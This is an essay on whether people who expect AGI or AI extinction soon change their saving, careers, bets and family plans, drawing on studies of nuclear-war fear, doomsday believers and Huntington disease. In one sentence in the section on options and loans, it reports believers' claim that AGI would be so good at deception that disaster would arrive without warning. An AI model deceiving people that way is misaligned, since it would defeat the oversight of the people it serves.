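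In *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, Slemrod (1988) compared 20 rich countries from 1981 to 1984. Gallup had asked people in each country to rate the chance of a world war within ten years on a scale from 0 to 10. Where the share of people who put the chance at 50 percent or more was ten percentage points higher, the private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower, after allowing for economic growth, the age of the population, public pensions and how many older men still worked.

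That effect is too large to take at face value. If only the people who thought war likely changed their behaviour, their saving rate would have to be about 41 percentage points lower than everyone else's. On average across the 20 countries, about 35 percent of people thought war likely and the saving rate was only 15 percent, so the fearful would have to spend about 11 percent more than they earned while everyone else saved about 30 percent of their income. The result also depends on how much weight large countries get. When Slemrod counted all 20 equally, the estimated effect fell by almost half and could have arisen by chance. Americans were the most fearful, with 54.5 percent giving war at least an even chance, compared with 30.3 percent of Swedes, yet the two countries had nearly the same private saving rate (9.6 percent in the United States and 9.5 percent in Sweden).

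National averages can't show whether the frightened people were the ones who saved less. To find out, researchers have to ask the same people about their fear and their saving. Slemrod describes an early attempt by Bruce Russett and Miles Lackey, who found no consistent relationship across several countries. But among individual Americans who saved anything, they found that the more fearful saved less.

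Russett and Slemrod (1992) followed this up with telephone surveys in April and October 1990, reported in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 1993. People who reported more fear of nuclear war were more likely to be running down their savings rather than adding to them. They also tended to report less favourable changes in how much they saved, and to plan to save less relative to what they were already saving. These relationships remained after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

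However, the fear and the saving were both self-reported, and nobody could assign the fear at random. Someone whose life is going badly may be more fearful and also be drawing down their savings, and a telephone interview can measure only some of the circumstances that could cause both. The surveys also came late, when fewer people expected war. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who saw at least a 50 percent chance of a world war within ten years had fallen from 52 percent at the end of 1983 to 29 percent in 1989.

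For saving, fear of nuclear war is a good comparison for fear of extinction by AI, since in both cases people think everyone might die on an unknown date. The comparison works less well for belief in AGI as a whole, because nobody expected nuclear war to make them rich, and few expected it to take their job but leave the rest of society intact.

### The pension at RAND

In the late 1950s Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, went to work at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Air Force intelligence had convinced him and his colleagues that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in nuclear missiles, and he didn't believe the world would escape nuclear war for long. In his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, Ellsberg writes that RAND offered an extremely generous retirement plan, but he and another young analyst, Alain Enthoven, did not join it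 because neither thought "we had a chance of collecting on it" (quoted in Nielsen 2026, *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner*).

Ellsberg lived to 92. The missile gap did not exist. By 1961, new intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States. The secret information both men had relied on was wrong, and very few people had been able to check it.

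This evidence is limited to two people and comes from one of them, who told the story almost sixty years later. They were in their late twenties, the youngest members of their department, and people of that age often neglect pensions. The story would be stronger evidence if their older colleagues, who had read the same intelligence, had also stayed out of the plan. But the two turned down generous terms, which is more deliberate than failing to open an account.

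The resemblance between Ellsberg's colleagues and people in AI safety is unusually close. Ellsberg writes that his colleagues felt they knew more about the danger than the generals or even the president, and that they were literally working to save the world. Nielsen, a web designer who blogs about nuclear history, heard the same tone in statements from companies like Anthropic, and was also reminded of the claim that AI researchers have taken up smoking. Nate Soares is a closer parallel because, like Ellsberg, he works full time on the disaster he expects and pays nothing into a retirement account.

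### Money payable after the end of the world

Harold Camping, who ran a Christian radio network in California, calculated that God would take the saved to heaven on 21 May 2011 and that the world would end five months later. Shortly before that day, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues offered some of his followers a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, paid after 21 May (*The economics of faith*, 2016). Nearly all took the $5, however large the later payment was.

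Professing a belief to an interviewer costs nothing, so a survey can't distinguish a sincere believer from someone who wants to seem loyal to the group. The experiment can, because the later money is worthless only to a person who really expects to be gone. If q is the chance a follower gives the prophecy, $500 afterwards is worth on average

(1 − q) × $500

which is less than $5 only if q is above 99 percent. A sincere follower lost nothing by taking the $5. One who was pretending lost $495.

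People may also prefer money now because they are impatient or doubt that a stranger will come back in a month to pay them. Augenblick and colleagues therefore made the same offers to Seventh-day Adventists, whose church also teaches that Christ will return soon but sets no date. The Adventists were generally willing to wait for a modest extra sum. Since they had as much reason as Camping's followers to be impatient or suspicious, the difference between the groups must come mostly from the date.

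The researchers also wanted to know whether people's faith weakens when it costs them more money. In their account, which borrows from Pascal's wager, people may hold a belief partly because it is rewarding, for example because it offers hope of heaven. Someone who believes for that reason should start to waver as the belief costs them more. Raising the later payment to $500 made almost no difference, which suggests that these followers either had no doubts or valued their faith at much more than $500.

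The experiment's main weakness is that only a few dozen people took part, all of whom had agreed to talk to researchers. It also concerned a single small payment, not how people ran their lives. Some followers reportedly made larger sacrifices. Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transport worker, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements warning people about the date. But reporters sought out such cases, and nobody knows how many followers kept up their pension contributions that spring.

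Researchers would learn almost nothing from making the same offer to people with short AGI timelines. Someone who believes there is a 50 percent chance that money will become useless within five years, with the risk spread evenly, would put the risk over four weeks at only about 1 percent. They should therefore accept $5.06 in four weeks instead of $5 today. Researchers would need to offer payments several years apart, and with that long a delay, it would be much harder to distinguish people's beliefs about AGI from ordinary impatience.

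### People with the Huntington gene

Huntington disease gradually destroys a person's memory, judgement and control of their movements. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and death follows about 20 years later. There is no cure. Each child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it, and everyone with the mutation eventually becomes ill unless they die of something else first.

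Chance decides which children of affected parents inherit the mutation, so those who do and those who don't should be alike in other ways. This gives researchers something close to a random experiment. *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) found that people with the mutation completed less education and less job training. A 10 percent shorter life expectancy lowered college attendance by about 10 percent. In an earlier version of the paper, which looked at college completion instead, the effect was 4 percent.

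They also used smoking and cancer screening to test whether people with less time ahead of them take less care of their health. People with the mutation smoked more and had fewer screenings. Both findings fit the reasoning about slow harms, because a person who expects to be seriously ill by 50 has less to lose from a cancer that would appear at 65.

The education result is the best evidence that a short expected life leads people to give up long training, though the disease itself may explain part of it. Huntington's can affect mood and thinking before anyone notices the involuntary movements, and a student who leaves college because of those early symptoms isn't reacting to a short life expectancy. Applying the figure to AGI is also risky. Someone who sees an even chance of extinction within five years expects to lose nearly half of their remaining years. If the figure applied to them,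 almost half of such people who would otherwise go to college would not. The known dropouts from MIT and Harvard are far too few to match that, but nobody has counted how many of their classmates share the belief.

### Acting healthy until certain

Most people who think AGI might kill them are unsure about it, and the same research team studied uncertainty directly. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2011) used data from 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who had a parent or other close relative with Huntington's and had not taken the genetic test. Starting in 1999, doctors examined them about every nine months for up to ten years. At each visit the doctors recorded how confident they were that the participant had the disease, but didn't tell the participant. Participants estimated their own chance of carrying the mutation and reported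 life events such as marriage, pregnancy and retirement.

After adjusting for age and sex, those who became certain that they carried the mutation, through a test or symptoms, were more than twice as likely to retire in a given period as those who were certain they didn't. They were also much more likely to report a major change in their finances or recreation. The unmarried ones were more likely to marry, and pregnancies were more common, although any child would have a 50 percent chance of inheriting the disease. The two groups showed no difference in new jobs, divorces or church activities.

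People who were uncertain behaved almost exactly like those who knew they were healthy. People with a 50 percent risk retired at the same rate as people with no risk, and so did people whose symptoms implied at least a 90 percent chance of having the disease. If behaviour followed the odds, someone with a 50 percent risk would fall about halfway between those who knew they were healthy and those who knew they had the disease. Only people with the most obvious symptoms showed some signs of change in pregnancy and recreation. When Oster and colleagues revised the paper, they gave retirement as their main example.

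Their estimates of their own risk were just as optimistic. Among people whose symptoms left doctors at least 99 percent sure they had the disease, the average estimate was 52 percent, and 11 percent said there was no chance. A 10-point rise in the real risk raised people's own estimates by less than one point. Only about 7 percent took the laboratory test over the ten years, even though it cost $200 to $300 and was perfectly accurate.

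Oster and colleagues explain all this with a model in which people enjoy looking forward to a good future, and so have a reason to believe in one. Suppose that being healthy is worth 1 and being ill is worth 0. Making the wrong plans, by living as if healthy when ill or as if ill when healthy, costs k. The pleasure of looking forward counts for a fraction δ (delta) of the real thing. A person who can choose what to believe does best to live as if healthy whenever the real chance of illness is below

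0.5 + δ(1 + k) / 4k

If looking forward doesn't count, δ is 0 and the threshold is 50 percent. If k and δ are both 0.5, it is 87.5 percent. If k is 0.5 and δ is 1, it is above 100 percent, so the person should never plan for the illness unless a test leaves them no choice. In the model, people can deceive themselves without consciously deciding to, for example by avoiding thinking about a trembling hand.

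This study has weaknesses too. Few participants were certain that they carried the mutation, so the differences between them and those certain that they did not carry it rest on small numbers. The questionnaire did not establish what a major financial change was, so it can't show whether people saved less. The study also enrolled only people who had so far chosen not to take the test, although most people at risk make the same choice.

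Untested people in Huntington families protected themselves by believing their risk was low, whereas people who expect AGI soon say the risk is high, and many read about it every day. This difference may matter a great deal, because someone inclined to avoid frightening news about AI would probably never have adopted a short timeline. People with short timelines may therefore act on a 50 percent risk more readily than people at risk of Huntington's do.

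### Ordinary beliefs about survival

People also misjudge how long they will live when nothing unusual threatens them. For *YOLO*, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) surveyed nearly 5,000 Americans aged 28 to 78 about their chances of being alive in one, two, five or ten years. A 28-year-old man has a 99.4 percent chance of surviving for five years, but men of that age put it at 92.8 percent on average, which implies a risk of dying twelve times the real one. People aged 68 were too optimistic, giving themselves an 82.4 percent chance of reaching 78 when the real figure was 71.4 percent. The young seemed to think too much about plane crashes and other rare events.

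People with larger errors were more likely to save nothing, even after the researchers accounted for income and education. That relationship was at least as strong as the one between saving and financial literacy. In a life-cycle model with these beliefs, young people saved 26 percent less than they would have with accurate beliefs.

The 26 percent is a model's estimate, not a measured shortfall in savings, and it depends heavily on how the researchers build the model. In an earlier draft, Heimer and colleagues put the figure at about 10 percent. The survey answers may also be misleading. People gave their chances of survival on a slider from 0 to 100, and anyone who tends to stop short of the ends will seem too pessimistic when young and too optimistic when old.

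The researchers reply that a different question produced the same pattern. When they asked people what age they expected to reach, women aged 28 said 84 on average, compared with 86 in official projections. But a two-year error is small and hard to reconcile with the other answers. A man who expected a 7.2 percent risk of death in every five-year period would give himself only a 59 percent chance of living from 28 to 63. Young people may not hold such a gloomy view consistently enough to plan their lives by it.

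In a further test, the researchers told half the respondents the true survival rates for people of about their age. Their answers hardly differed from those of the other half. If people keep their own view of their survival even after just reading the official statistics, a published forecast about AGI is unlikely to change many household budgets by itself.

### How close each case comes to AGI

These groups differed in how confident they were, whether they had a specific date in mind, whether they expected everyone to die together, and whether they thought they could prevent it.

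| Group | Confidence | Fixed date | Everyone dies together | Believers can prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public fearing nuclear war | Mostly moderate | No | Yes, or nearly | Hardly |
| Ellsberg and Enthoven | High | No | Yes, or nearly | They hoped to help |
| Camping's followers | Near certainty | Yes | No, the saved go to heaven first | No |
| People who know they have the Huntington mutation | Certainty | No, but a likely age | No | No |
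| Untested people in Huntington families | Around 50 percent, often more | No, but a likely age | No | No |
| Young adults asked about survival | Low | No | No | Partly |
| People with very short AGI timelines | From low to near certainty | Rarely | Yes, if they expect extinction | Some safety researchers hope to help |

The evidence conflicts on whether people change their plans before they are sure their future will be short. Russett and Slemrod found that saving fell as fear rose, whereas people in Huntington families mostly changed nothing until they were sure. The Huntington study deserves more weight because doctors measured the risk and followed the same people for years. Someone like Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance of extinction at about 50 percent, is as uncertain as a person with an affected parent and no symptoms. With γ = 1, such a person should save 22 percent of their income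 instead of 36 percent, but they will keep saving 36 percent if they behave like the untested participants in the Huntington study.

People can put off decisions more easily when a prediction has no fixed date. Camping's followers had to decide what to do with their money before 21 May 2011, but someone whose median estimate for AGI is 2031 can keep postponing decisions about their pension.

Whether others survive matters most for decisions about money and children. People with Huntington's may need care for many years and usually expect their families to outlive them, so they have reasons to keep some savings that a person who expects extinction lacks. Their marriages and pregnancies are also limited evidence about how people who expect AGI will behave, because they were hurrying to start families who would outlive them. A parent who expects extinction expects the child to die too, and would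 hurry only if they agreed with Julia Wise that a short, happy life is worth having.

The hope of preventing the disaster could reverse some of these effects. People who knew they had the Huntington mutation could do nothing about it, and many retired early or changed how they spent their free time. A safety researcher who is equally sure that time is short, but thinks their work might help, has a reason to put off retirement and holidays. Like Ellsberg at RAND, they might give up a pension and keep working instead of retiring early.

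## What conduct reveals about belief

Some critics think that people who predict AGI within a few years but still pay into a pension don't believe their own prediction. *You can't really bet on doom*, a LessWrong post, quotes a story along these lines from the psychologist Paul Bloom. He met a computer science professor who had told a festival audience there was a 99 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity in about ten years. Bloom asked whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education. The professor avoided the questions, and Bloom guessed that the man's view didn't affect how he lived.

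Two economists make a similar charge about investing and borrowing. Cowen (2026), in *Mistakes in financial economics*, tells people who fear AI to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay out if share prices fall a long way. Hardly any of them do, and he suspects that "deep down" they sense AI won't be so bad. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, has never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years. He thinks they obviously would borrow if they took their view seriously.

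### The argument in steps

Applied to pensions, the charge has four premises:

1. The person says AGI will probably make savings useless soon.
2. It is unreasonable to keep saving if savings will probably be useless.
3. People who sincerely believe something do what the belief makes reasonable.
4. The person is still saving.

If all four are true, the person isn't sincere. But many people who worry about AI never said savings would be useless. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, writes that the investment advice he gets from them is mostly bullish, such as buying Nvidia shares. They expect AI to become enormously powerful and see some chance that it kills everyone. He complains that optimists label them all doomers and then wonder why they don't behave as if the world were doomed.

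Bloom's question was fair, since the professor did make the prediction. But under the life-cycle formula with γ at 2, someone who gives the ordinary future a 1 percent chance should still save about 5 percent of their income, and most believers think that future is much more likely than that. A short future also doesn't always justify spending freely. One person who replied to Annapurna pointed out that hurrying through a bucket list makes sense only if those things won't be possible after superintelligence arrives.

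Critics also know little about other people's savings. The professor never said whether he had a pension, and Caplan can describe only the believers he has met. Nate Soares and several others have in fact stopped contributing to their retirement savings.

### How closely anyone's decisions follow their forecasts

It is doubtful that people do what their beliefs make reasonable, even with ordinary financial forecasts. Andre, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Have Economic Expectations?*, asked 2,953 British households what return they expected from UK shares over the next year. The households then divided an imaginary £10,000 between a share fund and a bond paying 3 percent. In standard models, someone who expects a return one percentage point higher should put another 4 to 6 percent of the money into shares. The households put in another 0.82 percent for each extra percentage point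 they expected, although they had stated their forecasts minutes earlier and had no reason to lie about them.

Many respondents had probably made up their forecast on the spot. Among those who said they had held even a rough expectation before the survey, each extra percentage point of expected return went with another 1.38 percent in shares, compared with 0.75 percent among the rest. In another experiment, researchers showed Americans an expert forecast of inflation. People with no earlier view changed their answers more than those who had one, but more of their change wore off within three days.

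People who predict AGI have usually thought about it for years, so they should resemble the group with earlier views. Among members of that group who expected returns below 10 percent, each extra point of expected return was associated with another 5.39 percent in shares, about what the models imply. This supports the critics, because people with considered, moderate forecasts seemed to act on them, at least with imaginary money. But the link was much weaker once people with very high forecasts were included, and expecting AI to end the economy is more extreme than any forecast about next year's share prices.

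### Why someone might keep saving

There are at least six explanations for why someone who predicts AGI soon might keep a pension, and each implies something different about how they behave otherwise.

| Explanation | What the person should do |
|---|---|
| Hedging against an ordinary future | Save less as that future seems less likely, and keep more of the money within reach |
| Automatic enrolment and habit | Carry on at the old rate until a new job or a form forces a choice |
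| Pressure from a partner or employer | Change private decisions before shared or visible ones |
| Belief held for group membership | Act on it in front of other believers, and hardly at all in private |
| Belief that is sincere but not felt | Change little for years, then a lot after something vivid happens |
| Inability to imagine the change | Change where somebody offers a ready-made plan |

Believers' own accounts support hedging most. The forum users who cut back from a very high savings rate, or put their savings where they could reach them sooner, acted as hedgers should.

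Habit is probably just as important, though people seldom mention it when explaining themselves. Andre and colleagues gave 2,063 British households £100 to invest, with either 20 or 80 percent already allocated to shares, and told them that ten participants would receive the proceeds. Those who started at 80 percent ended up with 24 percentage points more in shares than those who started at 20. The gap was 29 points among people with no earlier view of share returns and 15 points among people who had one. A workplace pension is a preset that lasts for decades. Habit can also keep a person from saving, as it may have done with Soares after he left Google.

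*You can't really bet on doom* focuses mainly on social pressure. People who make strange financial choices lose the trust of others, which makes it much harder to persuade officials that AI is dangerous. The post imagines a believer who proves their sincerity by spending their pension on a debauched farewell tour and a bunker full of weapons, which puts the sceptic off. Critics who demand such proof are asking for conduct that would give them another reason not to listen. Social pressure can also discourage saving. In *no one in my org puts money in their pension*, the London researcher said that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum pension. If so, a new colleague might have copied them without sharing their fears.

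The explanation closest to the critics' view is that people hold the belief in order to belong to a group. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen distinguishes factual beliefs, which evidence can change, from what he calls religious credence, an attitude people can take towards any idea that marks who they are. *The wide angle* (Van Leeuwen, 2026) gives climate change as an example of a factual question that has become a marker of identity. People can also use opposite beliefs in different parts of their lives. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* describes doctors and scientists who rely on evolution at work but reject it in their personal lives, where rejecting it shows commitment to a community.

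Jeff Kaufman once planned for rapid AI progress in his work on detecting pathogens while saving for retirement and booking dance gigs more than a year ahead. He explained the apparent inconsistency as a hedge, and when his forecast changed, he decided to stop his retirement contributions. Nikola Jurkovic moved his median date for AGI later after a slow year for AI, then earlier again nine months afterwards. Beliefs held only to signal identity shouldn't change with the evidence like that, although a whole community can shift its dates together, and some members may be following their friends.

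Other people accept the argument without feeling it. Shapira's interviewer in *Living with a 50% P(Doom)* largely agrees that AI is dangerous but has a stronger gut fear of nuclear war, because he has seen films about it. Whether such a person believes in AI doom depends partly on what belief is. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that believing something means generally acting and reacting as if it were true. A man who sincerely says that women and men are equally intelligent, but is slower to see brilliance in women, doesn't fully believe it and may be somewhere between believing it and not. By that standard, a safety researcher who works every weekend to prevent extinction, but never thinks about it when paying bills, believes in AI doom more than halfway.

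Calm is also poor evidence of disbelief. Matthew Gray, who has multiple sclerosis and sits on the board of a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, told the writer Ozy Brennan that he isn't very worried about the disease because he is "pretty sure the robots will kill me first" (Ozy, in *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom*). According to *You can't really bet on doom*, people with a fatal diagnosis change their non-medical spending surprisingly little, and few critics would conclude that all of them doubted the diagnosis.

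The same post points out that society has a standard plan for people who expect an ordinary life (university, a good job, a house, a pension) and almost nothing for people who don't. This may be why a new job is the most common large change believers report. No bank offers an account designed for people who think there is a 40 percent chance they will need it, but charities and training programmes will help them move into AI safety.

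### What a pension should do to a critic's estimate

If someone who says AGI is close still saves for retirement, how much that counts against their sincerity depends on how many sincere believers would have stopped. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people say AGI is close and half of them are sincere. Suppose also that 30 percent of the sincere ones stop saving for retirement, as do 5 percent of the insincere ones, perhaps because they never liked saving.

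| | Stop saving | Keep saving |
|---|---|---|
| 500 sincere people | 150 | 350 |
| 500 insincere people | 25 | 475 |

Of the 825 who keep saving, 350 are sincere, or 42 percent. A critic who initially put the chance that a person is sincere at 50 percent should therefore lower it only to 42 percent on learning that the person is still saving for a pension. Of the 175 who stop, 150 are sincere, so learning that someone has stopped should raise the estimate to 86 percent.

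Bloom's conclusion would require far more sincere believers to stop saving. If 90 percent of them did, only about 10 percent of the remaining savers would be sincere, and having a pension would be strong evidence that someone was insincere. Nobody has measured the real share, but it seems very unlikely to be near 90 percent, because sincere believers have so many reasons to keep saving.

Avoiding cigarettes and paying off a mortgage early would add less to a critic's case than independent evidence would, because a person who hedges against an ordinary future does both for the same reason they keep a pension. If all three habits were independent and equally telling, the estimate would fall to 29 percent.

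It would be more useful to look for conduct that an insincere person probably wouldn't copy. In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, the reader who sought counselling and moved into AI work was also giving all their donations to reducing existential risk. Someone who knew only about that person's pension would have judged them slightly more likely to be insincere than sincere.

### Dramatic gestures

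The 86 percent figure depends on very few insincere people giving up their pensions, which may not be true everywhere. If 20 percent of them did so instead of 5 percent, 100 of the 250 people who gave up their pensions would be insincere, and giving one up would raise the estimate only to 60 percent.

Wealth is one reason the share could be that high. An AI researcher with several million dollars in shares gives up very little by skipping a few thousand dollars of contributions a year, and can start again at any time. Daniel Kokotajlo's decision to run down his money is more telling, because he is spending money that would otherwise protect him. Colleagues' admiration is another reason. If any researchers smoke to show that they are fully committed to their belief, as Shyam Sankar claims, they are doing it for their peers, and someone who only wanted those peers' respect could do the same.

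Large sacrifices seem to be rare even in movements that name a date. The Millerites were American Christians who expected Christ to return by 1844. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) notes that thousands of people were associated with the movement, but only a few reports, largely anecdotal, describe members abandoning their businesses. It suggests that few people really believe in an apocalypse without good evidence. That may be right, but the inference has the same weakness as Bloom's, because some sincere Millerites presumably kept their shops open out of habit or for their families.

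### Options, loans and bets

In a good test of belief, acting on the belief requires a much larger sacrifice from an insincere person than from a sincere one. The offer of $5 now or $500 after the predicted end of the world met this standard, and critics of AI forecasts have looked for a similar test.

Cowen's put options are meant to work this way. He dismisses ordinary shareholdings as evidence, because someone who owns shares can be completely wrong about AI and still earn a normal return. According to Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk*, the usual replies are that believers did act, by buying Nvidia and getting rich, or that nobody can trade on an event this unforeseeable. The journalist Tom Chivers answered Cowen more carefully. He expects AI to boost the economy enormously, with some risk that it kills everyone, so betting on a market fall would probably lose money and would be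 pointless if everyone died.

Cowen replies that many disasters would frighten markets well before everyone died, leaving time to collect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $5,000 of puts would pay $100,000 in a crash, and that an ordinary crash has a 3 percent chance of happening this year. The puts would return $3,000 on average, less than they cost, because sellers charge extra for taking the risk. A believer who thinks AI adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of a crash with time to collect would value them at $4,500, still too little to justify buying them. If the believer thought AI added 3 points, the puts would be worth $6,000, and refusing them would need another reason.

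Many believers expect no warning before the end of the world. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), Cowen describes a debate in which they insisted that it would come as a complete surprise because AGI would be so good at deception. He objects that they are then predicting that neither events nor their own arguments will persuade any more investors. That prediction is awkward for people who hope to persuade governments. But an investor could accept their arguments and still buy AI shares for the profits to be made before the end, so share prices needn't fall as the warnings spread.

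Yglesias knows people with serious safety worries who recommend call options that pay only if the whole market rises a long way. Buyers otherwise lose everything they paid, so buying these options is much better evidence that someone expects an AI boom than buying ordinary shares. But an optimist with no fear of extinction would buy them too.

Loans come closer to testing belief in extinction, since the optimist in a bet on the end of the world has to pay first. The best-known wager on AI doom works this way, but it is almost no evidence of what either man believes. Caplan (2017) gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe $200, adjusted for inflation, if biological humans are still around on 1 January 2030. The terms amount to a loan at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation, and Caplan himself described it as mainly a bet that interest rates would stay below that. Readers asked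 how it differed from any other loan and pointed out that the sum was trivial. Yudkowsky added that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view. He had jokingly asked Caplan to bet on humanity's survival because he had recently lost two bets worth thousands of dollars while Caplan kept winning.

Greg Colbourn, who thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90 percent likely to bring doom, made a much larger bet in 2024. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the terms. The other party donated €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development. If Colbourn or any heir is alive at the end of 2027, he owes €20,000 plus inflation, a real interest rate of about 21 percent a year. He put the chance of extinction by then at nearly 50 percent, so he expected roughly to break even on average.

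Readers told Colbourn that a bank would lend more cheaply, but he had no stable income and couldn't get a bank loan. He said his main motive was to signal how serious he was. He also thought the campaign needed the money urgently, and hoped that his risky investments would more than double if humanity survived. One reader objected that when people bet for publicity, bets stop being a good guide to what anyone believes. Still, somebody who saw no real danger would expect to lose €10,000, which is a lot to pay for attention. Colbourn also offered to go as high as $250,000. In 2026 Caplan paid a Greg Colburn, presumably the same man, $250 in return for $500 plus inflation if the world survives to 2030.

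Caplan's complaint that believers don't borrow massively is weaker than it looks. Anyone with savings can spend those first and pay no interest. A borrower who means to repay has to keep the money available, and so gains little from borrowing it. Colbourn also found it hard to guarantee repayment. He had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce a contract with his house as security, and holding the funds in escrow would tie them up for years. Borrowing makes most sense for people who are nearly certain of extinction, have already spent their savings and don't mind breaking a promise, but lenders try to avoid such people.

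Unlike a bet on extinction, a bet on the arrival of AI can pay out while money still matters. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes one that Karnofsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, wins if the world economy roughly quadruples or collapses by the end of 2044, for $5,000. That deadline is too distant to test a five-year timeline. *You can't really bet on doom* recommends bets on nearer events that should happen on the way to AGI. Such bets would also protect someone who is right about disaster but wrong about the date by two years.

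Refusing to bet on a belief reveals less about sincerity than Caplan thinks. In a 2016 Econlib post, he called people who don't bet on their views "knaves". A reader answered that a very cautious person might turn down excellent odds on something they were almost sure of. A small enough stake would overcome that caution, but an insincere person would hardly mind losing it either.

### Giving up income

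According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving two months before it would have vested. This is a stronger test of belief than skipping pension contributions, because shares in a leading AI company can be worth far more than a retirement account, and because he would miss the money most if he privately expected an ordinary future. His departure is good evidence that he meant his warning, but not of how likely he thinks extinction is.

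Evan Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic, though he said in a reply to Coxon that he and others there do worry about AI killing everyone (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Goedecke explains in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that many of these researchers think a superintelligence could save humanity as well as destroy it, and that whoever builds the first one could stop everyone else. A researcher who believes that has a reason to stay and try to build a safe one first. His staying is therefore weak evidence of what he believes, because the job pays well and also suits his stated view.

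Goedecke thinks how long people have said the same thing is better evidence of their sincerity. Yudkowsky has been publishing papers on the danger of AI since at least 2008, when most people considered it science fiction. Such a record is convincing evidence for Yudkowsky and others who spoke up early, but consistency is weaker evidence for someone who adopted the view in 2025 along with a job where most colleagues already held it.

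### A study that could settle more

Researchers could learn much more by linking dated forecasts to later records. They would ask each participant how likely extinction, abundance and disruption each are by 2030, 2035 and 2045, and repeat the questions every six months. They would also ask whether the participant had an expectation before the survey, as Andre and colleagues did, what their partner expects, and who set up their pension.

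With the participants' consent, the researchers would then follow their pension and bank accounts, births and medical records. The accounts would show private loans and cancelled pension contributions that participants had not announced, and that therefore had no value as a signal to peers. Heart disease takes too long to develop, so the researchers would use medical records mainly to track smoking, cancer screening and whether people keep taking their blood pressure medicine.

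A study would need to match each person with a short timeline to someone who expects AGI much later but has the same age, income, education, city and family situation. Staff at AI companies should ideally be matched with colleagues who have a similar amount of equity. If 8 percent of the comparison group and 16 percent of the short-timeline group stopped their pension contributions over three years, researchers would need about 260 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If a quarter of childless people in the comparison group had a first child within five years, researchers would need about 460 childless people in each group for the same chance of detecting a 30 percent reduction among those with short timelines.

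The most revealing evidence would be how one person's saving changes over time. Someone who always disliked saving and now uses AGI as an excuse would have saved little even before they expected it soon. Someone who acts on their forecast should cut their pension contributions after it shortens, and perhaps raise them again if it lengthens. Job changes would help identify people who save out of habit, since a believer who saves only by default should stop after moving to an employer that doesn't enrol staff automatically.

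An experiment could test whether people who expect AGI soon keep living as before because they lack a plan. A randomly chosen half of the participants would meet a financial planner who turns their own forecast into a budget, including what they would live on at 70 if the forecast proved wrong. If many of them then changed their saving and the other half didn't, insincerity about the forecast would be a poor explanation for their earlier conduct.

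People who know that researchers can see their accounts may try to look consistent. To avoid this, the researchers could also compare account records from before the study began with forecasts that participants had already published online. People who refuse to take part, who might well include Bloom's professor, would be harder to study.
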